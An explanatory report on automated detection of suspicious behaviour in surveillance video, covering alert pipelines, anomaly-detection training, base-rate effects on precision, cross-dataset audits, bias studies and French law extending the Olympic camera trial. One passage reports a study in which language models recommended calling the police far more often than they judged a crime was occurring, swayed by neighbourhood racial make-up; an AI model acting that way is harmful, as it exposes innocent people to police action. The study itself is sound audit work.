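# Automated detection of suspicious human behaviour and its governance

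## What behaviour detection is and how an alert arises

Behaviour detection is the use of software to infer, from sensor data or records, that a person is doing, or is about to do, something the operator wants flagged. The data usually come from security cameras, but can also come from webcams, number-plate readers or police databases. When a rule is met or a score passes a set threshold, the software alerts a guard, police officer or manager, who looks at the footage or record and decides what to do. Railways use it to find people on the tracks, and shops use it to catch thieves. Some employers and examination bodies use it to monitor their staff and candidates.

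The usual argument for behaviour detection is that cameras far outnumber the people watching them. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), the official assessment of a French trial held around the 2024 Olympics. Operators' attention also drops after a fairly short time, which Dumitru and Spînu give as a reason for building their own system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026).

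Behaviour detection differs from facial recognition, which compares a face with stored faces to identify someone. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, distinguishes the two by purpose. Its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) describes "augmented" cameras as video devices with software that automatically analyses images, for instance to detect objects or analyse movements, and excludes devices meant to uniquely identify a person. The same equipment can perform both functions, though. Dumitru and Spînu's system recognises faces, reads number plates and looks for fights on a single graphics card.

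Crime forecasting by area uses past crime reports to map where and when police expect more crime. It does not observe anybody in particular, whereas a behaviour alert concerns a particular person or scene at a particular moment.

### From motion alarms to written instructions

The earliest automatic camera alarms reacted to changing pixels. This worked in an empty corridor at night, but outdoors, leaves, insects and headlights also changed pixels, and a single site could produce hundreds or thousands of false alerts a day. Later products compared each picture with a fixed background, which required laborious adjustment. By the mid-2000s, many companies were selling software that could tell a human shape from a car and apply a simple rule, such as "nobody in this yard after closing time".

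In March 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool. At the time, analysts searched drone footage by fast-forwarding through it. DARPA wanted software that could search thousands of hours of video for named activities and alert an analyst during a live operation. Its list of activities included digging, loitering, exchanging objects and evading a checkpoint, as well as smoking, shaking hands and kissing. Most of these are almost always innocent, so the software's output would have been of little use without an analyst who knew the place and the people.

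Neural networks trained on example footage have since replaced most hand-built descriptions of shape and motion, and the newest systems need only a written instruction. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes software running on live cameras at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. The software scores what each camera shows using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) uses a model that rates a scene from 0 to 1, following a prompt that lists signs of normality, including shopping, browsing and "appropriate social interactions". When a frame scores above a threshold, a video model receives a short clip and an instruction to identify anything suspicious, such as shoplifting or burglary.

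### One alert from start to finish

*YUTELA* (Yao, Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a working system. The researchers connected it to 31 existing security cameras at a college, a nightlife complex, a market and an arts centre, and ran it continuously for 170 hours.

Each camera sends its video to a small computer on the site. A detection model on that computer draws a box around every person in every frame, and a tracking program links the boxes between frames so that each person keeps the same number while crossing the picture. The number doesn't identify the person and may be dropped once they leave the picture. A pose-estimation model then reduces each person to a moving stick figure made of joint positions, and another model scores how unusual the figure's movement is. A simpler product would skip the pose and the score and test a rule instead, such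 as whether the box overlaps a forbidden part of the picture. In either design, mistakes carry forward, so if the detector misses a person, no later step can recover them.

Yao and colleagues' software sends alerts about objects straight to the user, but it first passes behaviour scores through a central server, which compares them with the scene's history to filter out false alarms. The user then receives the alert on a device and can send feedback. The average time from event to alert ranged from 6.8 to 15.4 seconds, depending on how busy the site was and the type of anomaly. Crowds slow the processing, which at one point ran 37 seconds behind the cameras at the nightlife complex.

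Dumitru and Spînu's software raises an alarm only when a detection persists over several frames. After an alarm about a violent act, it raises no more for five seconds, to avoid repeats. In their fire and smoke tests, the detector alone raised false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless clips. Adding the persistence test and some checks on size and colour reduced that to one, and the system still caught 23 of the 24 real fires. The software logs every detection but alerts the operator only to certain ones, such as an unidentified face.

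Staff make many of the choices that determine what triggers an alert. In the French trial, they drew the detection zones on each camera's picture and set the thresholds. For crowding they often chose a high threshold, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre. The Comité d'évaluation says the Cannes film festival produced no crowding alerts because the thresholds were high. Zones are difficult to draw because the picture is flat, so a passenger standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and shoulders over the track.

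An alert may contain very little information. In the French trial it gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark which part of the image had triggered it. RATP, the Paris transport operator, would have liked such a mark, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without one. According to CNIL's summary of the trial's rules, an alert could only draw attention and could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution. The operator also had to keep a register of what followed each alert. Human review of alerts is the main safeguard in most systems, though it has failed with gun alerts in American schools.

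### What the software looks for

Some systems report events defined in advance. CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* lists the eight allowed in the French trial: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal direction, entry into a prohibited area, a person on the ground, crowd movement, excessive density and fire. The software flagged some conduct, such as walking the wrong way down a corridor, but did not interpret gestures or moods. The Comité d'évaluation's position that the products performed no behavioural analysis is therefore true only on a narrow reading.

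Action recognition systems are trained on labelled examples of each action to classify what people are doing. Dumitru and Spînu's system sorts two-second clips of video into "normal", "fight" and "vandalism". It needs clips because a single frame of a hug can look like a frame of a brawl. They trained it on about 2,100 clips, and it classified 94% of a further 441 correctly. It can only assign those three labels, so it would have to label someone collapsing with a heart attack as one of them, quite likely "normal".

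Video anomaly detection software flags whatever differs statistically from footage that a model has learned to treat as normal, instead of working from a list of behaviours. Yao and colleagues keep a separate model for each camera. Once a camera has gathered about a million frames with usable body poses, the system retrains that camera's model on recent footage that the software itself has labelled normal. Over the 170 hours, this happened 59 times at the nightlife complex and nine times at the college. The same movement can therefore score differently on two cameras, or on one camera a week apart. This is deliberate, because people behave differently in a bar and on a campus, but it makes it hard to tell people in advance what will set off an alert.

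Emotion recognition infers emotions or intentions from the face, voice or posture. Dumitru and Spînu's system includes a small model that estimates emotion from faces. It runs only on people who are not in the face database, so it labels visitors but not enrolled employees. Such inferences are much harder to review than physical acts, because a guard can see in a clip whether someone climbed a fence but cannot be sure from it whether a person is angry, let alone whether they mean to deceive.

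Some systems do not fall on just one side of these lines. A document published by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, describes police cameras without facial recognition in Mannheim and on the Hansaplatz, a square in Hamburg. Software from Germany's Fraunhofer institute registers patterns of behaviour that are supposedly typical of someone preparing a crime, so it both observes movement and makes a prediction.

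Suspicion can also come from movement records, without any view of a person's body. A number-plate reader stores a plate, a place and a time. A single record is almost always uninteresting, but software can search millions of them for a pattern, such as a car that makes the same long trip several times a month and returns within hours, even if no single camera recorded anything suspicious. Reading errors affect these searches too, because a misread plate places a car somewhere it never was. Dumitru and Spînu's reader got the whole plate right in 27 of 33 video clips, even after combining several frames, though commercial readers may well do better.

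### Who decides what is suspicious

These methods do not measure suspiciousness as a physical property. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) defines an anomaly by its atypical visual or motion characteristics, which leaves open whether it is harmful. *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) notes that shooting is routine in a gun club. One response is to separate conduct that is wrong everywhere from conduct that depends on context, as *CueBench* (2025) does for a collection of test videos. It classes smoking and motorcycling as context-dependent, and theft, brawling and queue-jumping as absolute anomalies. The inclusion of queue-jumping suggests that much of the list reflects local manners.

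Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,203 home-camera videos for *SmartHome-Bench*. They found that users differ widely on what counts as an anomaly, so they wrote a taxonomy for their annotators to follow. Its entry for suspicious loitering includes unusual attire. The taxonomy also treats a cat alone outdoors as abnormal, and the researchers marked a model wrong when it called such a video normal. Videos on which annotators could not agree were labelled "vague abnormal" and counted as abnormal in the tests.

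Whoever writes the rule, labels the examples or words the prompt therefore decides what counts as "suspicious". This judgement is less visible in anomaly detection, but somebody still chooses which footage represents normal behaviour and how far behaviour must depart from it to raise an alert.

### Counting the errors

If a system meant to report abandoned bags raises an alert, the result is a true positive when there is an abandoned bag and a false positive when there isn't. If it raises no alert, the result is a false negative when there is an abandoned bag and a true negative when there isn't.

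This scheme still leaves room for disagreement. For example, a maintenance worker who is authorised to be on the tracks may set off an intrusion alert. The Comité d'évaluation calls this an "operational" false positive rather than a technical one, because the software did what its settings required. It is clearer to call the alert correct but not useful, since a useful alert must be correct and also give staff a reason to act. A vendor who counts correct alerts and a guard who counts useful ones can report very different figures for the same week.

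Three rates summarise the outcomes:

- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of real events that produce an alert.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that produce an alert.

Precision is the easiest to obtain, since staff only have to check the alerts they receive. Recall requires someone to find the events that the software missed, which means watching the footage, and French operators rarely had the staff for it. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic venue, the software had flagged two police patrols entering a detection zone. Nobody had checked whether other patrols had passed unnoticed until the committee asked. (None had.)

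The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. The two can be very far apart, because of the base rate, which is how common the sought behaviour is among everyone observed. Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of all cases, a share p are real events, and a fraction r of those produce correct alerts, giving rp. The remaining 1 − p are innocent, and a fraction f of those produce false alerts, giving f(1 − p). So:

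precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a shop has 10,000 visits and uses software with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Thefts in 10,000 visits | Correct alerts | Missed thefts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | about 100 | 29% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% |

The two rows assume the same detection and false-positive rates and differ only in the number of thieves, yet in the honest shop about 25 innocent customers trigger an alert for every thief who does. Detecting every thief, instead of four in five, would raise precision only to about 5%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall 25-fold, from the 1% assumed here to about one innocent visit in 2,500.

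This is also a reason to be careful with laboratory precision figures. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector reached a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, about 80% of which contained a weapon. In a school corridor or a station hall, that share is close to zero, so the same detector would have far lower precision there unless its false-positive rate were extremely small.

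## How the models are trained and why test scores mislead

Researchers build anomaly detectors in three main ways, which differ in what someone must supply beforehand: uneventful footage, videos sorted into normal and abnormal, or only a written description of what to look for. Most published scores come from the same few public video collections, and many drop sharply when the detectors are tested on footage from elsewhere.

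### Learning from uneventful footage

The first method needs only footage in which nothing untoward happened. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, uses a version simple enough to follow in full:

1. An image encoder, a network already trained on a great many pictures, turns each frame of normal footage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar lists.
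2. The software stores these embeddings.
3. It encodes each new frame in the same way and finds the five stored embeddings most similar to it.
4. It subtracts their average similarity from 1, which gives the anomaly score.

If x is the embedding of the new frame and n₁ to n₅ are its five nearest neighbours, then:

score(x) = 1 − [cos(x, n₁) + … + cos(x, n₅)] / 5

Here cos(x, n) measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 when they match exactly. A frame very similar to the stored ones scores close to 0.

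Other versions train a network to compress and rebuild normal frames, or to predict the next frame, and treat a large error as a sign of something unusual. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* that a powerful network can defeat this method by rebuilding abnormal frames just as accurately. Some detectors apply the same idea to stick figures instead of pictures. All these models learn how a place usually looks, or how the people in it usually move, and none has seen a crime in training.

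### Learning from whole videos

Marking the exact frames in which a robbery starts and ends is slow. Multiple-instance learning avoids this work by using a single label for a whole video. The usual dataset is UCF-Crime, which has 1,900 long surveillance videos, 1,610 for training and 290 for testing. Its "abnormal" label means that a crime or accident happens somewhere in the video, but does not give the time.

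Chen, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, cut each video into 32 clips, and their model gives every clip a score. All the clips in a normal video are normal. In an abnormal video at least one is abnormal, but nobody has recorded which. Training therefore looks at the highest-scoring clip in each video. In its basic form, the ranking loss (the number that training tries to make as small as possible) is:

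loss = max(0, 1 − A + N)

A is the highest clip score in an abnormal video and N is the highest in a normal one. If A is 0.6 and N is 0.5, the loss is 0.9, and training adjusts the model to raise A and lower N. With scores between 0 and 1, the loss reaches zero only when A is 1 and N is 0. Over many pairs of videos, the model learns to give high scores to whatever appears in the abnormal videos but not in the normal ones. Chen and colleagues use a closely related loss, treating the top clip score as evidence that the whole video is abnormal.

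The abnormal videos may share a setting as well as a behaviour. If most of the robberies took place in dim shops, the model could use a dim interior as a clue, and nothing in the loss discourages this. Chen and colleagues report that existing models rely too much on the scene and too little on the behaviour. Borodin and colleagues describe the same problem and add that models tend to miss subtle events, since a model can achieve a low loss by finding only the most obvious moment in each video.

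### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, need no surveillance footage for training at all. One approach compares each frame with sentences. In the system that Yin, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, describe, a language model first writes two sets of sentences for each type of anomaly, one describing the event and the other describing a calm scene. The software then measures how well each frame matches the sentences and averages the better-matching half of each set, which gives u₊ for the abnormal set and u₋ for the normal one. The score is:

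score = sigmoid((αu₊ − u₋) / τ)

The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The constant α, set just below 1, slightly lowers the abnormal side, while τ sets how sharply the score reacts. The frame's final score is its highest across all the types.

Yin and colleagues keep words such as "sparring" and "horseplay" out of the normal sentences, because these are too close in meaning to fighting, and favour descriptions of still, quiet scenes. This separates the two sets of sentences more cleanly, but presumably also means that children play-fighting will match the fight sentences better than any of the normal ones. The system partly corrects for this by also using each video's opening frames as a reference for what is normal there.

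*MoniTor* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) scores video frames from written descriptions of them. Five captioning models each describe the frame. The software compares these captions, and those from the previous five frames, with the picture and keeps the ten that fit best. A language model condenses them into a summary, then scores it from 0 to 1 using summaries of earlier frames, definitions of the relevant crimes from Wikipedia and a recent example for each score. The final score gives 70% weight to the current frame and 30% to the previous one. A new score appears every 0.6 seconds, about six seconds behind the camera. The language model works only from text, so it misses whatever the captions leave out. It is also prompted to predict what will happen next, thinking like a law enforcement agency and considering burglary, vandalism and arrests.

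The simplest approach is to show the model a short clip and ask for a 1 or a 0.

### What the test collections call abnormal

| Collection | Footage | Examples of abnormal events |
|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped1 and Ped2 | Pedestrian walkways | Bicycles, carts |
| CUHK Avenue | A university path | Running, throwing |
| ShanghaiTech | 13 campus scenes | Cycling, skateboarding, vehicles |
| CU Indoor Anomaly | Four university buildings in Bangkok | Falling, fighting, sitting on the floor |
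| UCF-Crime | Surveillance videos from many settings | Robbery, arson, shoplifting, road accidents |

Most of the events in the first three rows are harmless. A bicycle counts as abnormal in the UCSD footage because the training footage shows only people on foot. As Rashidi points out, these labels mark what is statistically unusual, which is not necessarily dangerous. A detector would also miss a pickpocket who moves like everyone else in a crowd, because nothing it can measure is unusual. UCF-Crime comes much closer to what a police force or a shop would want.

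Abnormal frames are not rare in the test sets. By Rashidi's count, they make up 82% of the test frames in Ped2, 56% in Ped1, 24% in Avenue and 6% in ShanghaiTech.

Researchers usually report results as AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold or on the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but an operator has to pick a threshold, and the results they get will depend on the base rate. Chen and colleagues also report average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. Their detector has an AUC of 0.885 on UCF-Crime and an average precision of 31%. On ShanghaiTech it has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.980, but its average precision is 60%.

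Tuning is a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues report the version of their model that did best on each collection, with a memory of 12 entries for ShanghaiTech and 20 for UCF-Crime. The choice changed the UCF-Crime AUC by less than 0.01, so it hardly matters here, but a buyer with a new camera has no labelled test set for making such choices.

### Rashidi's audit

In June 2026 Rashidi tested how much of a detector's score remains when it is used on different footage. The audit applied the nearest-neighbour method described above to four collections (Ped1, Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech), using four widely available image encoders. Each model learned what was normal from one collection and then scored test frames from all four. This gave 16 train-test pairs per encoder and 64 tests in all, 48 of which used different collections for training and testing. Each encoder scored 95,564 distinct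 test frames.

| Encoder | Mean AUC, same collection | Mean AUC, different collection |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| All four | 0.704 | 0.499 |

On average, then, the models did no better than chance on unfamiliar footage. The worst result was 0.340, for CLIP trained on Ped2 and tested on ShanghaiTech. A score that far below 0.5 means the model tended to rank the new scene's normal frames as more anomalous than its abnormal ones.

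DINOv2 had the best single result, 0.901 on Ped2, but also the largest average drop in score on unfamiliar footage. Rashidi concludes that a better encoder learns more detail specific to the camera and so transfers worse. The evidence is weak, because the four encoders' averages on unfamiliar footage differ by only 0.021.

The results are slightly more hopeful than the overall average for models trained on ShanghaiTech, the only one of the four collections with many scenes. These models averaged between 0.54 and 0.59 on each of the other collections. One of them, using DINOv2, scored 0.714 on Ped2, higher than its 0.686 on ShanghaiTech itself. Varied training footage may therefore help, although a score of 0.59 is still too low to be useful to a guard.

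Rashidi repeated the test on three of the collections with a different scoring rule, to check whether the original rule had caused the drop in AUC. The new rule summarises all the normal embeddings as a single cloud and measures how far each new frame lies from it. On these collections, the mean AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497 with the new rule and from 0.707 to 0.505 with the original.

In the audit, Rashidi set each threshold to catch 90% of abnormal frames and assumed 10 frames a second. The median across all 64 tests was 31,931 false alarms an hour, or about nine a second.

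An hour of footage at that speed has 36,000 frames, so the typical model flagged 89% of normal frames. A model that guessed at random would have to flag 90% of all frames to catch 90% of the abnormal ones, which comes to 32,400 false alarms in an uneventful hour. The headline number therefore mostly restates the chance-level AUC. When the training and test footage came from the same collection, the median was 26,406 false alarms, or 73% of normal frames, which is only a little better than guessing.

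It also counts frames, whereas an operator sees alerts. Any sensible product merges consecutive flagged frames into one alert. Dumitru and Spînu's software, for example, waits five seconds after a violence alarm before raising another. A limit like that would cap the total at 720 an hour, though an alarm that is on for most of the hour is still useless however the alerts are counted. Catching 90% of abnormal frames is also stricter than most operators would require, since a 20-second fight fills 200 frames and a guard needs only one alert about it. A higher threshold might catch many of the same fights with far fewer false alarms, but Rashidi did not measure results per event.

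Rashidi deliberately kept the detector simple. It processes single frames, so it can distinguish running from walking only by posture. Rashidi did not train it on the task and tried only one number of neighbours, five. The detector's mean of 0.704 on familiar footage is well below the 0.85 or more that published detectors often reach, so the audit alone does not show that those detectors would fail too.

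### Whether better detectors transfer

Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors, including their own, both on the collection used to train them and on a different one. The detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the collection they were trained on. None scored above 0.56 when trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, or the other way round, and the lowest scored 0.38. A weak detector is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for Rashidi's result.

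The cause of the collapse is less clear. ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime define abnormal behaviour differently, so a detector that has learned to look for bicycles and skateboards in the first has to find robberies in the second. This change of definition and the change of camera must both contribute, but neither study separates their effects. A railway that installs one product on 20 cameras uses the same definition on all of them, which ought to be easier. UCF-Crime includes many settings, so a score of 0.88 on it already reflects some ability to cope with unfamiliar places.

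Ignoring the background seems to help detectors work on new collections. *VQ-VAD* (2026) describes a detector that uses only body movements. Its developers trained it on normal movements from one collection and tested it on others without adjustment. It scored 0.751 on ShanghaiTech, about as well as several older detectors that had been trained on ShanghaiTech. It scored only 0.615 and 0.574 on two harder collections. *STEP* (2026) also reports that a body-movement model transferred well between ShanghaiTech and UBnormal, a set of computer animations. The version trained on animations raised slightly more false alarms on real people, who make many harmless movements that the animations don't include.

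The strongest counterexample to the audit is a system built on a multimodal language model. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) reports that it scored 0.853 on ShanghaiTech and 0.822 on UCF-Crime after training on pictures and videos with outlined objects, without using either dataset or any other anomaly collection. *Pistachio* (2025), a collection of synthetic videos with 31 types of anomaly, provides similar evidence. A detector's performance dropped markedly on types that were not in its training data, and the models that handled them best used knowledge from language as well as images.

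Models often fail on new footage, but failure is not inevitable. The other remedy is to keep retraining on each camera's own footage, as Yao, Ardabili and colleagues did at the nightlife complex and the college. This takes time for every camera, and whatever is common at a site becomes normal by definition.

### How well vision-language systems do

The recent results look much better than Rashidi's, but the tests are small and the conditions favourable. The Gemini figures below come from *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on clips of one to three seconds.

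| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOVA (Yin and colleagues) | UCF-Crime, with a list of anomaly types | AUC 0.899 |
| MoniTor (Yang and colleagues) | UCF-Crime, 290 videos, with definitions of the types | AUC 0.826 |
| MoniTor | 15 clips, about 45 minutes in total | Precision 83.4%, recall 79.2% |
| InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned (Borodin and colleagues) | UCF-Crime, one verdict per video | Precision 98.4%, recall 85.7% |
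| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Yao and colleagues) | ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips, no list | Precision 100%, recall 4.5% |
| The same model and prompt | The same clips, with a list of anomaly types | Precision 81.2%, recall 53.3% |

NOVA had no training on the task, yet its AUC is slightly above the 0.885 of Chen and colleagues' detector, which was trained on UCF-Crime.

The MoniTor field test is hard to generalise from. Yang and colleagues took the 15 clips from public datasets and from YouTube, where they searched for words associated with anomalies and chose videos of incidents such as gun robberies. A typical clip was three minutes long and contained an incident, whereas a real camera may record for months without one. MoniTor also did worse on longer videos. On UCF-Crime, its AUC was about 0.87 for videos of up to five minutes and 0.79 for those over ten, even after the researchers had filled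 its memory with examples beforehand. Of the events it missed, 40% involved people deliberately acting normally, such as shoplifters who browse and handle goods as other customers do. Another 35% began too mildly, often as an argument, and the score rose only after the violence had started.

Borodin and colleagues' best figures show how much such results depend on the base rate. Their fine-tuned model caught 120 of 140 abnormal videos and wrongly flagged about two normal ones, a false-positive rate of between 1% and 2%. About half the videos in that test were abnormal. If one video in 1,000 showed a crime, only about 5% of the videos the same model flagged would actually show a crime. Because the false-positive rate is based on only about two errors, the true rate could easily be half or double that, and the work of checking flagged videos would change accordingly.

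Detection rates can depend heavily on the prompt. Borodin and colleagues tried four prompts on six small models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 87% of abnormal videos with a two-sentence instruction but only 30% when the prompt included worked examples. InternVL3-2B, given worked examples, caught one of 140 abnormal videos. Fine-tuning on UCF-Crime removed most of this sensitivity, but the test videos came from the same dataset.

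In the Gemini test, the model improved most when it was given a list of the events that counted as anomalous. Without a list it almost never raised an alert, and longer, more careful definitions of "anomalous" did not reliably help. On CHAD, a second surveillance collection with sharper pictures, recall never passed 34% even with the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. But NOVA, MoniTor and the best Gemini runs all had a list of the events in the test, so their scores do not measure whether they can notice something nobody thought to list, which is much of the appeal of these systems.

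### Skin tone, sex, age and disability

Very few studies have checked whether video models treat groups of people differently. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) is the most direct. It used 8,400 short videos of computer-generated people performing 20 actions. The same figure made the same movement in the same place, but with seven different skin tones. A model that relies on movement should give the same answer for all seven.

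The researchers started with five action recognition models and dropped two that could barely recognise the actions. The other three changed some of their labels when the figure's skin tone changed. In one example, a model labelled a lighter-skinned figure as cartwheeling and a darker-skinned one, making the same movement, as performing capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, changed its labels most often. The researchers also tested whether particular pairs of skin tones caused more changes than others, but nearly all the differences were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

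Skin tone clearly affected the output, but the study does not establish that any group fares worse. The researchers did not test how often a change of shirt alters the answer, which would be a useful comparison. They also did not test judgements of suspicion, although a model that confuses a cartwheel with a martial art could plausibly confuse horseplay with a fight.

In an earlier check, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017), which describes the training data for these models, found little sign of gender bias, but the evidence on age was less clear. The classifier often failed to recognise crying when the person was not a baby. It also recognised adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home, though the ring may explain the difference.

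Bias can also enter earlier, when the software detects people in the picture. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars and found that they missed children 20% more often than adults, probably because children are smaller in the picture. In one set of night-time images, seven of the eight also missed women more often than men. By contrast, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that YOLO11, a newer and popular detector, showed no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone on still images. The consequences of missing someone depend on what the system is for. A system that fails to detect a child will not wrongly flag the child for theft, but it will also fail to raise an alert when the child is on a railway track.

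Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, came closest to testing suspicion itself. They showed 928 videos from Amazon Ring doorbell cameras to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, three times each, and asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a theft or an attempted break-in. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. Claude answered that a crime was happening in 12% of its responses and recommended calling the police in 44%. GPT-4 usually refused to answer.

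The racial make-up of the neighbourhood affected the models' recommendations, but the skin tone of the person in the video did not. The prompts gave no location, so the models presumably picked up something from the houses and streets in view. An audit restricted to the person in the video can therefore miss a bias that comes from the surroundings. All three models are long out of date, so the particular numbers matter less than the method, which anyone could repeat on a current model.

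We found no comparable audit of anomaly detectors for any of these groups, nor one of any video model by disability. This gap matters because a model trained by the first method to learn how most people walk may well give a high score to someone with a limp, a tremor or crutches. The Bangkok system's list of anomalies includes "A person sitting on the floor". A fairly inexpensive test could measure how often such people would trigger an alert.

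## How French law widened the Olympic experiment

In 2023 the French Parliament allowed behaviour detection on public cameras for a trial of under two years, built around the Paris Olympics. By August 2026 it had extended the trial to the end of 2030 and opened it to places where no event is taking place. These changes loosened the limits on where and for how long the software may run, but most of the original safeguards are still in the law.

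French towns and transport operators already had permits to film, but in July 2022 CNIL took the position that analysis software changes the nature of a camera and needs its own legal basis. A permit to film a square would therefore not cover the automatic analysis of everyone who crosses it. A vendor could argue, to the contrary, that the software merely helped staff to watch footage they were entitled to see.

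### The 2023 law

Parliament supplied a legal basis in article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Games. La Quadrature du Net (2023) and four other associations argued that the article was unconstitutional. The Conseil constitutionnel, or Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, disagreed. It did accept that automated analysis extracts far more information from the same pictures, and so it looked for specific safeguards. These were the main ones:

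- The software could run only at sports, leisure and cultural events whose size or circumstances put them at particular risk, in the surrounding area, and on the transport serving them.
- The risk had to be terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property alone did not qualify.
- A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The prefect could renew the authorisation if the conditions still held.
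- The software could report only predefined events.
- It could not use biometric data or facial recognition, or link automatically to other databases.
- People had to stay in control of it throughout.

The article allowed a prefect to end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer applied, but the Council interpreted this as a duty to end it immediately.

Some of these limits were less strict than they sound. The government lists the predefined events by decree, so it can change the list without going back to Parliament. The monthly limit was also renewable. Each use stayed short because its legal grounds ended when the event did, such as a football match or a festival.

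The trial did not authorise towns to use such software for everyday monitoring, but some evidently did so anyway. In December 2024, CNIL gave six municipalities formal notice over unlawful use.

### A failed extension and a successful one

The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), an opinion by the body that advises the French government on bills, summarises the official evaluation delivered in January 2025. The evaluation found that some types of event gave staff nothing they could use, while others brought a real benefit. It found no infringement of civil liberties and took no position on whether the law should change.

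Parliament first tried to extend the trial to the end of 2027 through an amendment to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the amendment on 24 April 2025. Article 45 of the French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill, and according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), the Council found none. The ruling concerned only procedure, so it did not prevent the government from putting the same extension into a more suitable bill.

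The government did so almost at once. By mid-May the Conseil d'État had given its opinion on a bill for the 2030 Winter Games. Article 35 of the bill, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, extended the experiment. This version kept the 2023 rules unchanged, ran to 31 December 2027 and required a second evaluation by 30 September of that year. The Conseil d'État approved it, reasoning that the state could decide at the end of the period whether to abandon the technique or make it permanent.

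The bill became law on 20 March 2026, by which time France had gone almost a year without a legal basis for the trial. Although the law was about the 2030 Games, the new end date fell more than two years before them, which makes sense only if the purpose was to test the software in good time.

The government was already seeking to expand the experiment before its renewal took effect. It sent the Conseil d'État a new security bill on 12 February, a week after the final vote on the Games bill, and revised it later that month. The Conseil d'État gave its opinion on the proposed expansion on 19 March, one day before the Games law was signed.

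This was the RIPOST bill, named after the French for "immediate responses to phenomena disturbing public order, security and tranquillity". In July 2026 a member of the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to restore the bill's camera article, in a version that tied the length of authorisations to that of the cameras' own permits. Parliament adopted the final text on 21 July. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August and struck down several parts. The camera provision is now article 50.

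### The safeguards in 2023 and 2026

The right-hand column below follows the text that Parliament adopted in July 2026, as published by the Sénat.

| Safeguard | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the experiment | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events | Sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk | Any event at particular risk |
| Other places | None, apart from event surroundings and transport | Buildings and places open to the public on a ministerial list, and their surroundings |
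| Kind of risk | Terrorism or serious harm to people | The same |
| Length of authorisation | One month, renewable | One month for events, three months for exceptional circumstances, both renewable; for permanently exposed sites, as long as the camera permit |
| When the grounds disappear | The prefect may end the authorisation; the Council made this a duty | The authorisation must be suspended |
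| What the software reports | Predefined events, listed by decree | The same |
| Who acts on alerts | Services named in the law | "The competent security services" |
| Biometrics and facial recognition | Banned | The same |
| Human control | Required throughout | The same |

One row is stricter than before, at least on paper, because the statute itself now includes the duty to stop. The others stayed the same or became looser.

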